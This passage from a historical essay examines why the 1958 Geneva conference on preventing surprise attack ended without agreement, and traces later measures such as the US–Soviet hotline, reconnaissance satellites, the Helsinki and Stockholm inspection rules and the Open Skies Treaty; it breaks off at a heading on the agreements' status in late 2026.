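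Kistiakowsky's worry is compatible with the working group's view that the United States would gain more from balanced inspection. The United States could learn more and still be in greater danger, because it expected to be the side attacked first and would depend on whatever forces survived.

Kistiakowsky wanted to combine inspection with limits on weapons, so that safety would not depend on a message arriving in time. Speed would then have mattered less, but inspectors would still have needed access. The August panel had already found that nobody could adequately check a limit on the number of missiles without "effective unrestricted ground and aerial observation". It also doubted rules that would make missiles slower to launch, because they would be extremely complicated to monitor and a government that broke them would gain an advantage over one that obeyed. Limits on bombers alone might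 make an attack easier to detect, but the panel thought they would weaken the American air force relative to the Soviet one.

Eisenhower acknowledged the difficulties and asked what the alternative was. He saw little hope in a world that put all its effort into weapons and secrecy. He also hoped that an inspection system for nuclear tests might lead to one for surprise attack. But he said he had never been committed to inspection against surprise attack beyond his 1955 proposal, made when only aircraft could deliver nuclear weapons over long distances.

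### Would the armies have to move first?

Eisenhower still hoped that inspectors would see the forces needed to follow up a nuclear attack. The Soviet experts in Geneva also expected an attacker to mass ground forces first, and control posts at railway junctions make the most sense if an attacker would do that.

The Soviet view had roots in military doctrine. The CIA's *Strategic Surprise* (1959), a study of Soviet propaganda, found that doctrine under Stalin held strategic surprise to be useful but never decisive, so armies would still have to win the war. Soviet writers amended the doctrine in 1955 to account for nuclear weapons. The study also reported signs that surprise had become more important in Soviet thinking since the announcement of the intercontinental missile in August 1957, but called the evidence fragmentary. The Soviet delegates may therefore have been defending a sincere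 view that was already losing support in the Soviet Union.

Wohlstetter thought it dangerous to plan on such a view. He called attacks that would be convenient for the defender "Western-preferred-Soviet strategies," such as one preceded by days of visible troop movements. He could imagine a Soviet government striking because it was losing a war elsewhere, because revolt was spreading through Eastern Europe, or because it expected an American attack. In the last case especially, its first aim would be to destroy American bombers and missiles, so it would have good reason not to alert them by moving an army.

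Eisenhower had a partial reply to this as well, asking where the Soviet Union would be after firing its missiles, since it would still be exposed to destruction. Kistiakowsky believed that the Soviet Union already had an operational long-range missile force, but Eisenhower questioned the number and accuracy of the missiles. He thought the Soviet Union would need at least a few years to have enough of them to stop fearing retaliation. He was right to doubt the number, as Soviet deployments of intercontinental missiles lagged behind American ones until the late 1960s, according to the U.S. State Department.

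But his argument depended on American weapons surviving the first strike. A sudden attack made little sense if they would survive, whether or not troops followed, but if they would not, watching for troops might give no warning of the strike that destroyed those weapons.

### Forces that could survive an attack

The working group had reached much the same conclusion in August. It wrote that the purpose of restricting forces was less to increase warning time than to make a massive surprise attack "as unrewarding as possible". The group thought it extremely important for the United States to make its retaliatory forces less vulnerable, even with an agreement. It also worried that an agreement might create a false sense of security, leading Americans to neglect their defences and their allies to let NATO weaken.

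Wohlstetter's main subject was vulnerability. He argued that deterrence depended on how many hydrogen bombs could still reach their targets after an attack, although many commentators believed that simply having a few was enough to deter anyone. The weapons had to survive, receive an order, have enough fuel to reach the enemy, get through its defences, and destroy targets that might be in shelters. In one example, ten bombers at ten separate, heavily protected sites faced an attack by thousands of missiles, and each bomber had about one chance in a million of surviving.

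Spreading bombers among more bases would help, but it would be expensive. He estimated that a squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers and equipment cost about half a billion dollars over five years, and that a single $16 million missile might destroy it if it had no other protection. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker would destroy about ten dollars' worth of bombers for every dollar it spent.

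Wohlstetter's analysis also gave some support to a Soviet complaint. The Thor missiles going to Britain were close to the Soviet Union and, according to press reports, would not have blast-proof shelters, so he doubted that they would survive an attack and be able to retaliate. Missiles that were close to the enemy and useful only for striking first might look like preparations for an attack, and he thought they could provoke a war instead of deterring one. He considered that suspicion mistaken in the case of a democracy, but he could see why a Soviet planner might have it.

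In Schelling's terms, protecting forces lowers $h$, the value of a successful surprise attack. If $h$ falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the risk that each side can tolerate before it is tempted to strike rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Protecting forces, unlike adding warning, does not depend on anyone reading an ambiguous signal correctly, and a country can do much of it without the other side's consent. According to the State Department Office of the Historian, a science panel told Eisenhower that an American anti-missile system could not play a part before 1964 or 1965, and turned instead to dispersing and hardening forces and improving warning.

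This reasoning complicates the case for arms limits, because hiding a few missiles matters more when the limits are low. Schelling considered two countries with equal numbers of missiles, where each missile fired has an even chance of destroying one of the enemy's. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack. If it starts with 200, an attacker needs just over 200 to bring it below that level. If it starts with 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it starts with 800, more than 2,400. A few hidden missiles could therefore be enough if each side is limited to 200, but with a limit of 800 the attacker would have to hide more than 1,600.

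The example assumes that the attacker fires everything at once, and Schelling warned against treating it as a general argument for an arms race. But it raises a serious difficulty for the Soviet demand to abolish nuclear weapons, since inspectors might miss hidden ones. Wohlstetter likewise concluded that if only small, vulnerable forces were permitted, a violator could gain an overwhelming advantage by concealing a few weapons. Limits of the kind Kistiakowsky wanted could still have reduced the danger if they left each side enough protected weapons to retaliate.

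### Proving that no attack is coming

Schelling thought that inspection by itself had poor prospects as a warning system. He called looking through photographs for signs of military movements "simply obsolete". A useful system would need a vast organisation that could send trustworthy reports within a few hours at most, and eventually within minutes, without too many false alarms. He saw no assurance that anyone could build it.

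He was more hopeful that inspectors could help a wrongly suspected government reassure the other side. A government planning an attack will try to hide its preparations from inspectors, but one that is wrongly suspected wants to show where its bombers are. Such a system can therefore be useful in a crisis even if it could not catch a determined cheat.

Schelling used Gromyko's example of a meteor on a radar screen that might lead Soviet bombers to take off towards the United States. American bombers would respond, and each side would take the other's bombers as proof of a real attack. To stop this, the two governments would have, at best, a few hours to agree on a way to turn their bombers back together, and each would need to see that the other was doing it. Aircraft might deliberately fly where the other side's radar could follow them, but only if someone had planned the routes in advance.

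The observers the West proposed for airfields could have helped warn of an attack by aircraft, and the posts the Soviets proposed could have helped warn of troops moving by train. Inspection could have given much less reassurance about missiles, because a missile that could fire at a few minutes' notice would look the same whether or not its government meant to use it.

Schelling therefore wanted inspection systems to have more capacity than their everyday work required. He suggested that if the test-ban talks produced a network of inspectors, governments should choose their number, locations, transport and radios with a military crisis in mind as well. If a government then urgently needed someone to confirm that its bombers were still on the ground, the inspectors would already be in the country with equipment both sides had accepted.

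## Why did the conference end without agreement?

The delegations disagreed about the agenda from the start and had not settled it when they left. On 12 November, as the delegations prepared for their second private meeting, observers in Geneva saw a risk of a "double deadlock", according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Two Geneva Meetings*. American, British and Soviet diplomats had opened separate nuclear test ban talks there on 31 October, and those were also stuck on their agenda.

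American planners had thought they could manage without an agreed list of subjects. In September Minshull suggested a footnote to the delegation's instructions saying that the two sides need not agree on the "objects of control", the forces and facilities that inspectors would watch, as long as each could discuss the ones that interested it. The conference roughly followed this approach. The Western delegations submitted papers on observing aircraft, missiles and other forces, and on 28 November the Soviet delegation submitted its plan for control posts, zones and troop cuts. The Soviet side rejected the Western proposals, and the Western side did not take up the Soviet ones. Experts from East and West never held a working session on missiles.

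### The adjournment and the notes of January 1959

On 18 December the ten delegations agreed to report to their governments but could not agree on when to return. Kuznetsov told reporters that his side had wanted to work through Christmas and New Year and that the West had insisted on "an interruption". He had then suggested returning on 5 January, but the Western side refused to set a date. According to the newspaper report in Papers Past, officials said the two sides would use diplomatic channels to find a frame of reference that would make it worth coming back.

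At the press conference, Kuznetsov also accused the West of gathering intelligence for a surprise attack. He spoke as though the Western delegations had revealed this purpose in Geneva. But TASS transcripts show that Moscow radio had told listeners on the opening day that the Americans were coming for information about Soviet weapons, so the accusation was ready before the experts had done any work.

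On 10 January 1959 the Soviet government sent a note asking to resume the conference on the 15th, which gave the Western governments five days to reassemble their delegations. It sent similar notes to Britain, France, Italy and Canada. Sobolev (1959) circulated the text at the United Nations in *Question of Measures to Prevent Surprise Attack*. The Soviet government blamed the Western governments for the interruption and argued that the danger of surprise attack was growing daily, but it did not propose a new frame of reference. It referred them to the declaration of 28 November and other papers identified in the conference's interim report for its position on the substance.

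The note also changed the conference's task from studying measures that "might be helpful" and reporting on them, as the official title described, to drafting recommendations on "immediately practicable measures" for preventing surprise attack. If the American government had accepted the invitation as written, it would have returned to the same argument on slightly worse terms.

According to the U.S. State Department's historians, by the time the conference was suspended the Western side was convinced that the Soviet side would never confine the talks to inspection and observation. It had also concluded that any future talks would have to consider disarmament measures that bore on surprise attack. The department dates the suspension to 21 January 1959, a day before the date on the United Nations' *Question of measures to prevent surprise attack* (1959), an American note to the Secretary-General.

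This was a considerable change, and General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had to respond to it within days. In *Memorandum From Twining to McElroy* (1959), he noted that the conference could not reconvene without revised terms of reference. He was commenting on a State Department proposal for a group to study surprise attack together with related disarmament proposals, the combination that the Chiefs had tried to keep off the American agenda in August.

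### Why neither government changed its instructions

The two sides had come expecting different conferences, and by January both governments more or less said so. This is the simplest explanation for the deadlock, but it is incomplete, because governments can change their terms of reference. When the test-detection experts quarrelled over their agenda in the summer, the Soviet delegates sent for instructions and gave way after a day. The test-ban negotiators also got past their dispute, and Clemens and Griffiths describe them arguing about earthquakes in January. Something must have made both governments hold their ground over surprise attack.

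In July, Killian told President Eisenhower that the technical side of the problem was "so inextricably involved with military and political factors" that a study limited to it would not mean much. Eisenhower was inclined to agree, according to a memorandum published by the State Department Office of the Historian. Four months later, his delegation nevertheless arrived in Geneva to conduct an almost purely technical study. Foster still had to ask Washington before bringing up force limits, and three days before the recess the American missile working group described the subject as off limits, according to the memorandum released by the CIA.

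The historian Jeremi Suri treated the conference as a test of Eisenhower's leadership in a 1997 article, *America's Search for a Technological Solution to the Arms Race*. The subtitle presents the conference as a challenge for "Eisenhower revisionists", the historians who had come to believe that Eisenhower, once thought passive, was firmly in charge of policy. Some of the evidence does weaken their view. Eisenhower accepted Killian's point but left the question of limits to a committee of three officials, who had not settled it by the end of the summer. After the conference he distanced himself from inspection against surprise attack, which his delegation had just spent over five weeks advocating. A president closely directing the policy would probably have noticed the mismatch earlier.

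Foster blamed the instructions. On 30 January he told Dulles and a panel of outside advisers that the participants agreed it would be useless to resume on the "narrow technical-military basis" they had been given, according to a record published by the State Department Office of the Historian. He wanted to explore limits on weapons in combination with inspection. Senior Defense Department officials had insisted on the narrow basis, but Foster said many of the department's officers on his staff were now interested in looking for possible agreements.

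Broader instructions might still not have produced an agreement. The American scientists favoured caps on aircraft, missiles and submarines, while the Soviet government wanted fewer foreign troops in Europe and no nuclear weapons in Germany. The two sides' aims overlapped on bombers, since a cap on airborne aircraft would have partly met the Soviet complaint about American flights. In return, the Americans would have wanted limits on Soviet missiles. The Joint Chiefs' staff had argued all along that an agreement covering only a few types of weapon would hurt the United States more, and giving up bomber readiness for nothing would have been the clearest example. With broader instructions, Foster could have discussed bombers much more fully, but he would then have met the Soviet refusal to discuss missiles.

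The governments also disagreed about whether inspection or disarmament had to come first. Dulles told Foster and the advisers that there must be confidence before anyone could reduce arms, and that safeguards against surprise attack might provide it. Gromyko had argued in September that inspection had to wait for trust and disarmament. The dispute continued for years after the conference. According to Clemens and Griffiths, Soviet negotiators rejected a new American scheme for inspection by zones in 1962 because it meant "inspection prior to disarmament", which they regarded as espionage.

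### Missiles and secrecy

The Soviet refusal to discuss long-range missiles is the best evidence for blaming the Soviet side. Kistiakowsky reported that the Soviet experts considered the subject outside the scope of the meeting. An inspection system that left out missiles could have done little about the attack that most worried Western governments.

The Soviet refusal may have been only an opening position. In October, CIA analysts had predicted that the Soviet government would probably agree to discuss control over missiles only if the subject was tied to long-range bombers and bases. The American delegation could discuss observing bombers, but it could not offer to limit them or to give up bases, so nobody at the conference tested whether the refusal was absolute. Still, the same analysts thought the Soviet leaders were unwilling to neutralise any advantage they believed they had in missiles,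 and nothing Foster or Kistiakowsky brought back from Geneva suggests otherwise.

Foster gave the advisers a more interesting reason for the refusal than stubbornness when he compared keeping missile bases secret with hardening them. The comparison is close to exact. Let $q$ be the share of a country's missiles that an attacker can locate, and $k$ the chance that the attacker destroys a missile it has located. The share that survives is

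$$1 - qk$$

Secrecy lowers $q$, the share of missiles the attacker can find, and hardening lowers $k$, the share of those it can destroy. A given proportional cut in either has the same effect. Suppose the attacker can destroy 90% of the missiles it finds. Then 10% survive if it can find them all, and 73% survive if it can find only 30% of them. To get the same result with every location known, the defender would have to build shelters that cut the attacker's success rate from 90% to 27%.

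A government that had built concrete shelters could let foreign observers in and lose fairly little, because the shelters would still work after the visit. The Soviet government relied on secrecy instead, and would have given up its main protection on the day inspectors arrived. Its first intercontinental missile base, at Plesetsk, was still under construction, and a handful of large missiles in the open would have been easy targets for American bombers.

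Secrecy also hid how few missiles the Soviet Union had. According to the U.S. State Department, American intelligence estimates in these years tended to overstate Soviet progress, and by early 1960 they had produced the idea of a coming "missile gap". Observers at the launch sites would have quickly corrected the estimates, and the Soviet government would have lost much of the prestige and bargaining power that came with them.

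Foster seems to have been impressed by the display of strength. He described the Soviet delegates as confident to the point of arrogance about their missiles and their economy, and wondered whether their government wanted only to "keep us talking while they keep gaining". He may have been right that it was playing for time, but a government with few missiles ready would have had as much reason to stall as one that was pulling ahead, and probably more reason to keep inspectors away.

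The access the Soviets offered fits the secrecy explanation well. They were prepared to accept six posts on their own territory and flights over eastern Siberia, but neither would have reached their main missile and bomber bases.

### American intelligence

Any secrecy the Soviet Union lost would be an intelligence gain for the United States. As Minshull had noted, American policy treated this as a benefit. When Foster listed the results of the conference for the advisers, he began with "some useful intelligence on Soviet military thinking". He thought the Soviet delegates had shown what their government valued, and therefore where the United States might later bargain to its advantage.

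That supports Kuznetsov's charge less than it may seem to. Foster was describing what his delegation had learned by listening, which happens in any negotiation and which both sides could do. The CIA analysts had expected the Soviet delegates to do the same, withholding technical details so that the Americans would reveal as much of their thinking as possible. Stronger evidence for the charge is that some American officers wanted to base the talks on intelligence alone. They lost that argument in Washington but won the one over force limits, so the delegation could offer little except inspection. The Soviet delegates must have found it hard to distinguish from a delegation that wanted only intelligence.

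There is no sign that the United States planned, as Kuznetsov alleged, to use the information for an attack. American officials also worried about what inspection would expose on their own side. Kistiakowsky grew more worried about this as the talks went on, and the missile working group had avoided being candid about the American programme even with its French and Italian colleagues. Given their own secrecy, the American experts should have found the Soviet attitude easy to understand.

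### Was it a failure over inspection zones?

The delegations in Geneva did not negotiate over inspection zones, so it is somewhat misleading to say that the conference failed over them. The two sides had negotiated over zones in the spring of 1957, when each redrew the other's boundaries. In Geneva, the United States had agreed to discuss zones only as illustrations, so its delegation had no authority to negotiate or accept a boundary. The Soviet side proposed actual zones, but it tied them to troop cuts and a nuclear ban in Germany that the Western experts could not discuss either.

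The American condition kept the experts from committing Western governments to an inspection system for Central Europe, as Washington intended. But it also meant that the Americans did not respond to the Soviet map with their own, which might have shown whether the Soviet government would move the boundary on its map east in exchange for a concession.

The description is better as a prediction of what would have happened next. Foster thought the Soviet side had exposed its real thinking by proposing the 800-kilometre belt with "obviously inadequate inspection measures". The Western governments wanted to see bomber and missile bases deep inside the Soviet Union, but the Soviet government had left all its main bases outside its zones, for reasons Foster explained. If the delegations had settled their terms of reference in the first week, they would probably have disagreed over zones by the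 third. That disagreement would have been more useful, because each government would have learned what the other might trade.

### Berlin and Germany

The Berlin crisis is an obvious possible cause, because it began the day the conference opened, and the Soviet note on West Berlin came the day before the declaration in Geneva.

But the delegations already disagreed over the agenda before the Berlin note arrived, for reasons that went back to the summer. The test-ban conference also met in Geneva during the Berlin crisis, with three of the same governments, and Soviet negotiators there were taking what Dulles called a rigid line on inspection. Yet it resumed in January after a Christmas recess and continued, with occasional breaks, for three years. If tension over Berlin had been enough to stop the surprise attack talks, it should have stopped the test-ban talks as well.

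Berlin helps to explain why the surprise attack talks never resumed. When Foster proposed broader talks on 30 January, Robert Lovett, a former secretary of defense, doubted that the United States could hold them while Berlin and Germany were so critical. He had found European business people sympathetic to the Rapacki Plan. John McCloy, a former American high commissioner in Germany, had just returned from Europe. He thought the British were inclined to compromise, de Gaulle was being difficult, the West German chancellor was losing touch with opinion at home, and Italy had no government. Negotiations about troops and nuclear weapons in Germany would have heavily strained the alliance. Foster suggested analysing the Rapacki Plan anyway, partly because he expected to show that it was unsound.

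Dulles was more flexible in private than his government's public position suggested. He could imagine accepting a Central European zone in return for German reunification. He also suggested that any new American studies of surprise attack should take account of German and European security.

Bernhard Bechhoefer, whom Clemens and Griffiths quote, judged that the Soviet Union would have allowed modest access to its territory in return for some assurance that Germany would not get nuclear weapons. If he was right, the Soviet plan was a genuine offer, and the West never explored it. Foster came home convinced that the Soviet government felt very strongly about Germany, which supports Bechhoefer's view of the motive. But Foster said the Soviets feared the threat a *reunified* Germany might pose. The two sides' aims for a zone were close to opposite, since Dulles was prepared to consider one in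 order to get a reunified Germany, while the Soviet government was offering one largely to keep Germany weak.

### Propaganda

Both governments prepared for failure. In September, CIA analysts thought the Soviet delegates might make the talks political from the outset, or at some stage "provoke a breakdown in a propaganda context favorable to themselves". Kuznetsov's press conference and the note of 10 January fit the second forecast well. The Soviet government proposed to return within days on unchanged terms, so it could appear eager to continue with very little risk that the West would accept.

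The Americans also cared about who would take the blame. Dulles told the advisers on 30 January that if the test-ban talks broke down, he wanted the cause to be an unreasonable Soviet attitude to inspection, not a change in Western aims. There is little reason to think he judged the surprise attack conference differently. American newspapers had been predicting failure before the delegates met, and on 11 November a Moscow commentator cited their reports that Washington doubted the experts could achieve anything definite.

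Propaganda explains how the conference ended better than it explains the deadlock. A government that wanted only to embarrass its opponent would not have needed to specify 82 control posts, divide them among countries and say how many officers would serve at each. The American scientists would not have needed to work out the weaknesses of their own system. Both sides also met in private, when they could have made their speeches in public. After more than five weeks across the table from the Soviet delegates, Foster thought they might be stalling, but he also thought some mutually advantageous measures might be possible. He told the advisers that without such measures the next ten to fifteen years would be bleak.

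### Did the experts make progress anyway?

Foster objected to the view that the lack of an agreement had made the talks futile. He urged the advisers to study the documents the United Nations had published. The State Department's historians also credit the conference with technical progress.

In the summer, the two sides had settled some of their arguments with data from real explosions. The surprise attack experts produced no comparable data. They came closest to a shared finding on the point that an attacker would have to mass ground forces first, but two of Dulles's advisers doubted that Soviet policymakers believed it. On missiles, the American working group came home with a list of questions it could not answer, including whether an observer's warning could reach his government in time.

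The progress was mostly on the Western side. Foster thought that experts from the other four Western countries had learned a great deal and that the Americans had come to better appreciate the value of inspection, whether partial or comprehensive. Kistiakowsky, a member of the same delegation, told Eisenhower on 12 January that he had become more and more impressed by the hazards of inspection, according to the State Department Office of the Historian. Both men nonetheless recommended combining inspection with limits on weapons.

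The Interagency Working Group, chaired by Kistiakowsky, had reached that conclusion in August. Much of what the delegation learned in Geneva was therefore already available to its government before the conference. The conference did persuade more people, including military officers who had not been expected to agree. Killian took the opportunity to ask Eisenhower for a sustained study of how to monitor preparations for surprise attack, overseen by a standing group of senior officials. Eisenhower agreed and wanted a charter naming the people who would do the work and their agencies.

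## Which of its ideas were adopted later, and what made them acceptable?

Within weeks of the recess, the State Department proposed that several agencies study surprise attack together with related disarmament measures. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed to a study, but according to Twining's memorandum, they wanted its subject to be "Disarmament Measures" instead of "Increasing Protection Against Surprise Attack". They also wanted its recommendations to stay within existing policy, which included no limits on the combat readiness of American forces. The study group could examine such limits only to prepare answers in case another government proposed them. Under this rule, it could hardly have recommended the cap on airborne bombers that Kistiakowsky favoured.

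A list of documents in the Office of the Historian's *Arms Control and Disarmament* shows that officials were still discussing the proposal that spring. Charles Coolidge, a Boston lawyer and former assistant secretary of defense, then led a broader State and Defense Department study. He reported shortly before the ten-nation disarmament talks due to open in March 1960. In *Letter From Gates to Herter*, the new secretary of defense, Thomas Gates, replied that the current defence programme already matched Coolidge's advice on American forces, and put off comment on the rest. A rough note attached to the letter suggests that the Defense Department disagreed with the report's conclusions.

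Coolidge's group had orders to prioritize surprise attack and unintentional war. It concluded that neither was suited to separate negotiations, and cited the failure in Geneva as an illustration. It could see no practicable agreement that would prevent a surprise missile attack, so it recommended forces that could survive one. For example, if an attacker needs three missiles to destroy one, 1,800 missiles will destroy only 600 of a defender's 1,000, leaving 400 to retaliate.

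The group also sorted inspection by how quickly the information had to arrive. Inspectors monitoring readiness, such as whether warheads are with their missiles, need full access and fast, reliable communications, and a failure could be disastrous. Inspectors checking the size and composition of forces can be less precise and take longer. The Western experts in Geneva had concentrated on readiness, but most of what governments later agreed to inspect in Europe changed more slowly.

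Coolidge proposed a European inspection zone to guard only against ground attack. The United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union would disclose the size, composition and location of their forces in most of the Low Countries, Germany, Denmark, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. Joint teams would check the information, with help from aircraft and radar. The zone left out Soviet territory, which made it less useful to the United States but easier for the Soviet government to accept. Unlike the Soviet plan of 1958, the proposal required no troop cuts and no ban on nuclear weapons in Germany. The ten-nation talks collapsed in June 1960, weeks after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. Europe had no agreed system of military inspection for another 26 years.

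### The hotline

To guard against accidental war, Coolidge's group suggested that each side station senior officers in the other's capital, with direct communications home, to verify ambiguous incidents such as an accidental nuclear explosion. The ultimate step might be a "purple telephone" between the Soviet premier and the American president.

Similar ideas were circulating by 1962. NATO's 1979 *Draft Study on Confidence Building Measures* lists notification of manoeuvres, fixed observation posts, mobile teams and exchanges of military missions among the proposals of the 1960s, and cites an American paper of November 1962. The Soviet government had proposed fixed posts first, and now the West was interested in them too.

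The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 showed how slowly Kennedy and Khrushchev communicated. Some of their messages took many hours to transmit and translate, and Khrushchev had his last offer read over Moscow radio to save time. On 5 April 1963 the Soviet delegate at the Geneva disarmament talks accepted a direct link between the two governments "immediately, without waiting for general and complete disarmament", as Clemens and Griffiths recount. The two governments signed the agreement on 20 June. In August, however, a Soviet statement still made measures against surprise attack conditional on partial disarmament.

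The Soviet government dropped its usual condition when it accepted the hotline but kept it for inspection. A communications link doesn't expose missile bases, put foreign officers on either country's territory, or require either government to believe the messages it receives.

The hotline opened on 30 August 1963 and used teleprinters, not telephones. Its main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. Each side wrote in its own language and enciphered its messages with keys that it used only once.

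In June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* by mistake. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American carrier aircraft were flying to the scene only to investigate. This was the kind of reassurance Schelling had hoped inspectors could provide. Johnson could have sent the same message to cover an attack, but Soviet ships were following the American fleet and could see where the aircraft went.

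Later agreements added more communication channels, including the American and Soviet Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers of 1987 and the military communications that the United States and Russia set up over Syria in 2015 to keep their forces from clashing (Zagorski, 2024).

### Satellites

Within three years of the Geneva conference, the United States had obtained much of the information about missile bases that the Soviet delegates had refused to discuss there. In August 1960 an American Corona satellite returned a capsule of film covering more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. By September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25.

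Coolidge's group had foreseen how important reconnaissance satellites would be. It proposed banning weapons of mass destruction from orbit but deliberately left reconnaissance satellites out of the ban, although it expected the Soviet Union to oppose them. The Soviet Union began flying its own in 1962 and gradually stopped objecting. In their 1972 agreements on missile defences and long-range missiles, both governments promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means of verification", which chiefly meant satellites. They were accepting a practice that was already more than a decade old.

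Satellites also made it less risky to let inspectors in. Secrecy could no longer protect fixed launch sites, so the Soviet Union built hardened silos instead. A foreign officer who reported a silo's location would have told the Americans little they did not already know.

The early satellites could not give warning of an attack, because their film took days to reach an analyst. From the early 1970s, American satellites with infrared sensors could detect the heat of a missile launch and report it almost at once. The missile working group in Geneva had worried that a host country could cut the inspectors' telephone lines, but satellites did not depend on those lines. A launch is the last sign of an attack, however, so the warning for an intercontinental missile was still about half an hour.

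### Notification and observers at Helsinki

In Europe, the first measures that governments adopted concerned armies. On 1 August 1975, 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act, which concluded a conference on security, borders, trade and human rights. They agreed to announce exercises of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days in advance. Each state could decide whether to invite observers and whether to announce large troop movements. The commitments were politically but not legally binding. For the Soviet Union, they covered only a strip 250 kilometres deep along its European borders.

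According to NATO, the Western allies deliberately left limits on military activity out of their proposals and made sure that nothing would hinder their plans to reinforce Europe. The Warsaw Pact states never accepted that building confidence should be separate from restricting forces. The two alliances had disagreed over much the same issue at Geneva in 1958, but they could announce exercises without resolving it.

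By early 1979 NATO countries had announced all 13 of their exercises above the threshold and invited observers to nine. Warsaw Pact countries had announced all nine of theirs and invited observers to five. Observers at Warsaw Pact exercises often had only a few hours, could not move freely and saw staged demonstrations. Hungary also announced two smaller exercises, one a day ahead and the other on the day itself.

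NATO's analysts considered even this an advance for such secretive armed forces, but doubted that the measures would do much to resolve a crisis. In September 1981, with Poland in turmoil, the Soviet Union held a large exercise, Zapad-81, in the western Soviet Union and the Baltic. The American government complained that the announcement left out required information, including the number of troops, but other states had no right to inspect the exercise.

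### Inspection at Stockholm

The Stockholm agreement of September 1986 created that right. It applied from the Atlantic to the Urals, and a state could not refuse a valid request. The Vienna Document, first adopted in 1990 and last updated in 2011, lowered the thresholds. The table gives the main rules for ground forces.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna Document, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
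| Exercises that states must announce | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Observers | Voluntary | Required from 17,000 troops | Required from 13,000 troops |
| Inspections a state must accept each year | None | 3 | 3, plus up to 15 visits to check data |

Under the Stockholm rules, the host had to reply to an inspection request within 24 hours and admit the inspectors within 36 hours of the request. Up to four inspectors could stay for 48 hours. States also had to announce exercises of more than 40,000 troops by the previous November, and could not hold exercises of more than 75,000 unless they had announced them a year before that. The exercise rules were mild force limitations, because a state could keep any number of soldiers but could not assemble a very large number for an exercise at short notice.

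In 1958 Killian doubted that inspectors could give dependable warning unless governments also agreed on limits. The Stockholm agreement gave inspectors a rule to check. Two divisions in the field might be training or preparing for war, but if their government had not announced them, it had broken the agreement, and other governments could ask why.

The Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *JPRS Report* (1988) includes news reports of one such inspection, which West German officers made in East Germany in August 1988. About 14,000 Soviet and 500 East German soldiers were on exercise southeast of Berlin from 8 to 14 August. The exercise was large enough that East Germany had to announce it, but too small to require observers, so West Germany could send officers only by requesting an inspection.

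East Germany approved the request on 11 August. Four officers arrived in their own vehicles at noon the next day, 36 hours after West Germany had applied. East Germany gave them two helicopters and two cross-country vehicles, and officers from its defence ministry went with them. The inspectors left on the 14th, after their 48 hours were up, and West Germany had to send a report to all the other signatories. One inspector, Colonel Otto Grote, told journalists that everyone had been very businesslike. He declined to evaluate the exercise but said that two Soviet divisions had taken part. Asked whether such visits changed how soldiers saw the enemy, he said that years of training could not disappear in a few weeks or months.

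An officer at one of the 1958 Soviet control posts would have watched a single railway junction, under a chief from the host country, while Grote's team could fly over the whole exercise area. But the control posts would have operated all year, whereas three 48-hour inspections cover less than 2% of a year. The Stockholm system could settle a suspicion about an army that was already visible, since 36 hours was too short to hide two divisions, but it was far too slow for missiles.

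The Soviet Union admitted inspectors to missile bases under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987, which abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By August 1988 American teams had also inspected former missile sites in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. By combining disarmament with inspection, the treaty satisfied both the Soviet government, which had always wanted the two to go together, and the Americans, who would not disarm without inspection. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe similarly limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks and provided for inspectors to check compliance.

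### Open Skies returns

President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's aerial inspection idea in May 1989, and NATO and the Warsaw Pact began talks in February 1990, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*. Soviet negotiators resisted opening the whole country. The states signed the treaty on 24 March 1992, three months after the Soviet Union broke up, and it took effect on 1 January 2002.

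NTI's *Treaty on Open Skies* lists the number of flights each country had to be ready to accept: 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, and 12 each for countries such as France, Germany and Italy. An observing state had to give at least 72 hours' notice of its arrival. Its cameras could show objects about 30 centimetres across, and officers from both countries flew on the aircraft. According to the Wilson Quarterly (2021), a host could not close any part of its territory, and other members could buy copies of the images.

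Forty-two flights a year is about one every nine days. With three days' notice, a host could finish or postpone many of the preparations that inspectors in 1958 would have looked for, so the flights gave little warning of an attack. They were more useful to countries without satellites, which could take or obtain pictures without relying on a larger ally.

### Why these measures became acceptable

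Satellites made inspection less of a threat to Soviet security and may have been necessary for the Soviet government to accept it, but they were not enough. The United States and the Soviet Union both had them by 1962, 24 years before the Soviet government accepted inspection on its own soil.

Borders matter most for explaining Helsinki. Between 1970 and 1972 West Germany signed treaties accepting the existing frontiers in practice and establishing relations with East Germany, and the four occupying powers reached an agreement on Berlin. Western governments could then join a European military agreement without having to decide again whether to accept that East Germany existed. In 1960 Coolidge had tried to avoid this problem by drawing the inspection zone along rivers and other terrain features. The Soviet government also wanted the Helsinki conference in order to have Europe's frontiers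 declared inviolable, which the Final Act did. NATO's account suggests that the West took the chance to add some military content to an otherwise political agreement.

Narrower aims made the later measures easier to accept. The hotline affected no weapons, and the Helsinki rules mostly required governments to announce what other armies would soon notice anyway. The delegates at Stockholm left out missiles. Negotiators in Europe made progress partly by setting aside the threat of a massive nuclear strike, which had brought the experts to Geneva. By then both sides were relying on submarines, silos and their own sensors to reduce that danger.

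The change of Soviet leadership best explains why the Soviet Union accepted compulsory inspection. The wider notification zone did not depend on a new leader, since Leonid Brezhnev had offered in 1981 to extend it to the Urals in return for a Western concession. Compulsory inspection came only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985. In August 1986 he sent the chief of the Soviet general staff to Stockholm to announce that the Soviet Union would accept it. Open Skies needed a still larger political change. This does not show that Gorbachev could have made the same offer in 1958, when the base at Plesetsk was still under construction and secrecy was its main protection.

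### Where the agreements stand in late 2026

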